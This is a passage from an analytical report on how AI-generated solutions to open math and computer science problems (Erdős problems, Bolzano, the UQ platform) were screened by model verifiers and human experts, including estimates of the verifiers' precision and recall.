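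Nobody graded the 488 answers that the verifier held back, and some may have been good. By the time the results appeared, other AI efforts had solved six Erdős problems that are not among the 13. Aletheia may have found no solution to these, or found one that the verifier or the first round of human graders rejected. Most of those graders were not specialists in the relevant fields, and the team accepted that quick grading might produce more mistakes.

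### Open problems taken from research papers

In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) screened a much larger set of answers. They had models extract about 3,800 open problems from research papers, mostly in combinatorics and theoretical computer science. Their system worked on each problem for two or four rounds, with one model writing proofs and another criticizing them. Before people read the promising results, further model calls compared them with the original question and looked for gaps.

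| Source of the problems | Problems | Flagged as promising | Counted as solved | Solved, share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent preprints | 1,600 | 250 | 90 | 36% |
| STOC 2026, a leading computer science conference | 420 | 41 | 4 | 10% |
| Earlier computer science conferences | 900 | 57 | 40 | 70% |
| A combinatorics workshop | 880 | 137 | 80 | 58% |

The last column measures different things in different rows, so its figures can't all be read as precision. Only the STOC figure counts solutions that the researchers checked carefully and that the original papers' authors confirmed. Two of the four confirmations covered only the main idea of the proof. The researchers selected those four results themselves, so 10% is a minimum, and other flagged answers may also be correct.

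The other three figures are estimates that rely partly on language models' judgments, so they partly measure agreement between models, which is weak evidence when models share errors. Zámečník and colleagues took feedback from many of the papers' authors as a sign that the estimates were reasonable. The failures they saw resemble those in the Erdős study, including missing assumptions, proofs of weaker statements and rediscoveries of known results. They did not systematically review the unflagged answers, and they acknowledge that the screen can miss useful ones.

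### The UQ platform since 2025

The UQ team expected the expert review to continue on its website, where anyone can rate an answer. The site's leaderboard still shows ten solved questions, as it did in September 2025, though it has added two models, GPT-5 and K2-Think. GPT-5 has the highest pass rate so far, with 88 accepted answers (17.6%), but its page on the site lists no solved questions. K2-Think had none of its 498 answers accepted.

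A shortage of reviewers is a likely explanation for the zero, which doesn't mean that all 88 answers are wrong. The leaderboard doesn't show how many answers people have checked, and GPT-5's answer about the road from Sweden to Finland, for example, had no human review. If GPT-5's accepted answers were right as often as the earlier ones, about ten would be correct.

UQ's *All Questions* still lists 500 questions, and the site's only news item is the release of the original paper in August 2025. The leaderboard includes no models from 2026, so its results are weak evidence of what current models could solve.

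### How many correct answers did the cascade reject?

The cascade rejected 3,807 of the 4,000 original answers, and the expert review of accepted answers can't show how many of the rejected ones were right. The table assumes that 11% of the 193 accepted answers, or about 21, are correct, and shows what this would imply under three likelihood ratios.

| Assumed likelihood ratio | Correct answers in all | Correct answers rejected | Recall |
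|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 158 | 137 | 13% |
| 10 | 49 | 28 | 43% |
| 23 | 21 | 0 | 100% |

All three rows are equally consistent with the pass rates and expert verdicts, so the cascade may have accepted every correct answer or rejected most of them.

In the 25-question comparison, reviewers also judged 97 rejected answers and found none of them correct. Based on the first row of the table, we would expect three or four correct answers among the 97, and based on the second, one at most. This is weak evidence that the cascade may have had a higher likelihood ratio on UQ than on the exam. But the 97 answers cover only 25 questions, and the reviewers may have missed a correct answer to a hard problem. They also rated the judge's reasoning, which could have influenced their own verdicts.

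A larger random sample of rejected answers would give a better estimate but take a lot of expert time. Under the second row, experts would have to read about 140 rejected answers to find one correct answer.

Validation takes less work when people later solve a question, because their solution can be used to check the models' earlier answers. By the time Nie and colleagues wrote their paper, people had solved two of the 500 questions. The team itself solved one of them by identifying a half-remembered comic as a 1971 *Jeff Hawke* story. Anyone can now check whether the cascade rejected a model's answer that named the same story.
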